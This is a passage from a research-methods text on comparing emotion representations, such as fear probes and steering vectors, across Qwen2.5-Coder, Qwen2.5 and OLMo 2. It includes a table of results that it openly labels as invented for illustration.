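*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B. The main direction again tracked pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.81 in Claude. But the two models differ in family, developer and post-training, so Hollowell could not attribute the remaining differences to any one of these. As a cleaner test, the paper proposes repeating the procedure on the instruct version of the same Gemma model.

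A researcher can study code specialization the same way, by comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with its general sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, and with OLMo 2 7B, which is from a second family. All three are base models. The researcher gives them the same stories about 100 everyday situations. Each situation has one story that conveys fear and one for each of several other emotions, and no story names its emotion. The researcher computes the vectors and trains the probes on the stories about 80 of the situations, then tests them on the stories about the other 20.

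The probe should distinguish fear from anger rather than from calm, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and a direction for pleasantness alone could not separate them. The researcher should choose the best layer separately for each model, using part of the training stories, because emotions can peak at very different depths. Repeating the test with stories from another source is also worthwhile. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the second main direction tracked emotional intensity with a correlation of up to 0.45 for stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 for those written by Apertus.

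To test steering, the researcher adds each model's own fear vector while the model continues a neutral opening. The vector's length should be the same fraction of the average hidden-state length in every model. Readers who do not know which model wrote a text then judge whether it is fearful. The steering effect is the percentage of fearful continuations with the fear vector minus the percentage with a random vector of equal length. The code model may continue some openings with code instead of prose, so the researcher should check its unsteered output first.

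If $s_c(M)$ is the score of model $M$ for concept $c$, the specialization effect and the family gap are

$$E_c=s_c(\text{specialized})-s_c(\text{sibling}),\qquad F_c=s_c(\text{sibling})-s_c(\text{second family})$$

The researcher would calculate $E_c$ for several general concepts, because a gap for fear alone might be peculiar to fear. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across training runs that differ only in seed, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Without repeated runs of Qwen2.5, the researcher could estimate $\sigma$ roughly from the seeds of Pythia-410M. That estimate may not suit a 7B model, and it may also be too high for sibling models that share most of their training.

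*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives some idea of what to expect for the feature geometry. It compared the similarities among 21 emotions in base and instruct models from six families. In five families, the base and instruct versions had a correlation of at least 0.92, while correlations between these families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of the sixth, Gemma 3 1B, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with every other model, but its hidden states nearly all pointed the same way, which makes the measure unreliable. If Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5 had a correlation of 0.95, code training would have changed the geometry no more than ordinary post-training does. A correlation of 0.5 would be unusual, provided both models ran at the same precision. Precision matters because, in a related test, 16-bit and 8-bit runs of the same model had a correlation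 of only 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 for Mistral 7B.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Invented results | Probe accuracy, fear or anger (%) | Steering effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89 | 30 |
| Specialization effect $E$ | −2 | −22 |
| Family gap $F$ | 4 | 4 |
| Seed variation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ | 2.1 | 4.2 |

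In this example, the probe result generalizes. All three models encode the difference between fear and anger, and the code model differs from its sibling by no more than one would expect from different seeds or families. In the steering results, however, fear strongly affects the output of both general models but hardly affects that of the code model. A researcher who studied only Qwen2.5-Coder would wrongly report that models encode fear but hardly use it.

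The second family matters for this conclusion. If OLMo 2's steering effect were 10 points instead of 30, the family gap would be 24 points, slightly larger than the specialization effect. Code training might still have weakened the effect of fear in Qwen, but a weak effect would no longer be unusual for a general model. Anyone making the claim would then have to name the families in which fear affects the output.

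The researcher should also try the sibling's fear vector in the code model. If it raises the share of fearful continuations by 30 percentage points, fear can still affect the code model's output, and the code model's own vector was probably a poor estimate of the relevant direction. If the sibling's vector also has little effect, fear may affect the code model's output less, or may act through a different direction.

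Even a clear gap between these two models could come from Qwen2.5-Coder's longer training rather than from the code in its training data. Repeating the comparison with Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B would not rule this out, because Code Llama also had extra training, but it would show whether the gap is specific to Qwen. If the steering effect fell by about 20 points there too, the result would probably apply to more than one code model. If it fell by only 3 points, the claim should be limited to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.
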